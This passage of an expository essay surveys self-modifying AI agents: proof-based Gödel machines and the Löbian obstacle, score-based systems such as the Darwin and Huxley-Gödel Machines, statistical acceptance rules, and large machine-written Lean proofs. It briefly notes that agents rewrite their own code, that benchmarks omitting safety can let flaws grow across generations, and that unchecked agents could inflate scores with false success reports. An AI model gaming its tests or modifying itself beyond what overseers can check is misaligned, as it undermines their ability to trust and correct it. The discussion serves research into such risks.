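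However, the certificate puts no condition on calls that used to fail. The shape that *lean-green* checks leaves the case for numbers open, so (2 3 4) could come to mean anything. The certificate also preserves wrong answers, because a change that corrects one is not a conservative extension. Suppose a program has to decide whether to press the button in the procrastination example. Whether it currently presses or waits, the policy rules out a change to the other action. A target theorem would allow a change to the action with the higher expected utility, provided the agent can prove that it is higher.

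The tower avoids the Löbian obstacle because each certificate covers one specific rule, and Lean checks it when the change is proposed. The tower does not require a proof in advance that all future changes will be acceptable. Proving that in Lean would require the principle "if Lean proves that a change is conservative, then it is", an instance of Lean's own soundness schema. The theorem in *lean-green* avoids this difficulty because its gate checks shapes rather than proofs, but such a gate accepts only changes that its designers anticipated.

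### Test scores instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the original Gödel machine's proofs with results on programming benchmarks. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a testing tool that helps one coding agent may confuse another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of ordinary program code and a language model that stays fixed. It then repeats a cycle:

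1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

On SWE-bench, which involves fixing problems in real software, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 cycles solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The improvements also helped with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored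 19.0% and the best one 59.5%.

Keeping weaker agents was useful, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues goes further and rates an agent mainly by its descendants. It estimates an agent's potential as the pass rate across all test attempts by the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 18 of 80, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 52 of 80. A's own score is higher, 60% against 40%. But B and its descendants have together passed 60 of 100 tests, compared with 30 of 100 for A and its descendants, so the system is more likely to build on B.

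This estimate correlated with the agents' actual potential for further improvement at 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures in two earlier systems. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found an agent that solved 56.67% of the tasks, and the better of the two earlier systems reached 53.33%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours.

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of this potential would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. An agent inside its world cannot repeat its own future, so it does not meet these conditions.

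The Löbian obstacle does not arise in either system, because neither has to infer that something is true from the fact that a proof of it exists. But nothing guarantees what a new agent will do outside the tests. This is tolerable in an experiment, where the agents run in isolation and the archive keeps every earlier usable version. It would be less tolerable for an agent that overwrites the only copy of itself. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also never have to judge a new rule for accepting agents, which is the hardest kind of change, because they cannot edit the program that selects parents and maintains the archive.

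The tests can also measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the problem may grow over successive generations. Moser and colleagues show that if the proposals in a list can depend on a search program's choice, the program cannot in general reliably find even one true improvement, even when the list contains some.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between requiring proofs and relying on scores alone. The system accepts a change only when the statistical evidence that it is an improvement is strong enough, and it limits the risk of mistakes over the whole series of changes rather than for each one separately. The evidence shows improvement only on the measure that the designers chose.

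The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) points out that a fixed benchmark also stops being useful once the agents have learned everything it can test. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), the benchmark becomes harder as the agent improves. The agent proves theorems and Lean checks the proofs, so the agent cannot inflate its score by reporting false successes. However, Lean does not check whether the agent's changes to its own code are improvements.

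### How far machine-written proofs reach

Since Kumar's project, formal proofs have become far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

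The libraries came with test programs that feed them large numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. A proof can also cover the inputs that such testing never tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of these tests, no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, provided that the hardware and operating system behave as modeled in the proofs.

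Claude has written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

These projects divide the work the way the suggester-verifier architecture does. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

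Kumar was held back in large part by the amount of proof work, which machines can now do on a much larger scale. But the library proofs do not address the Löbian obstacle. They are about fixed programs that do not act on proofs, so they never require the step from "this is provable" to "this is true". A self-modifying agent in Botworld would still need that step, and the large cardinals that Fallenstein and Kumar use to justify it.

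Deciding what to prove also remains hard. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is writing the right specification and correctly modeling the program and its surroundings. "This program never crashes" is a fairly simple specification, whereas a target theorem needs a full definition of expected utility.
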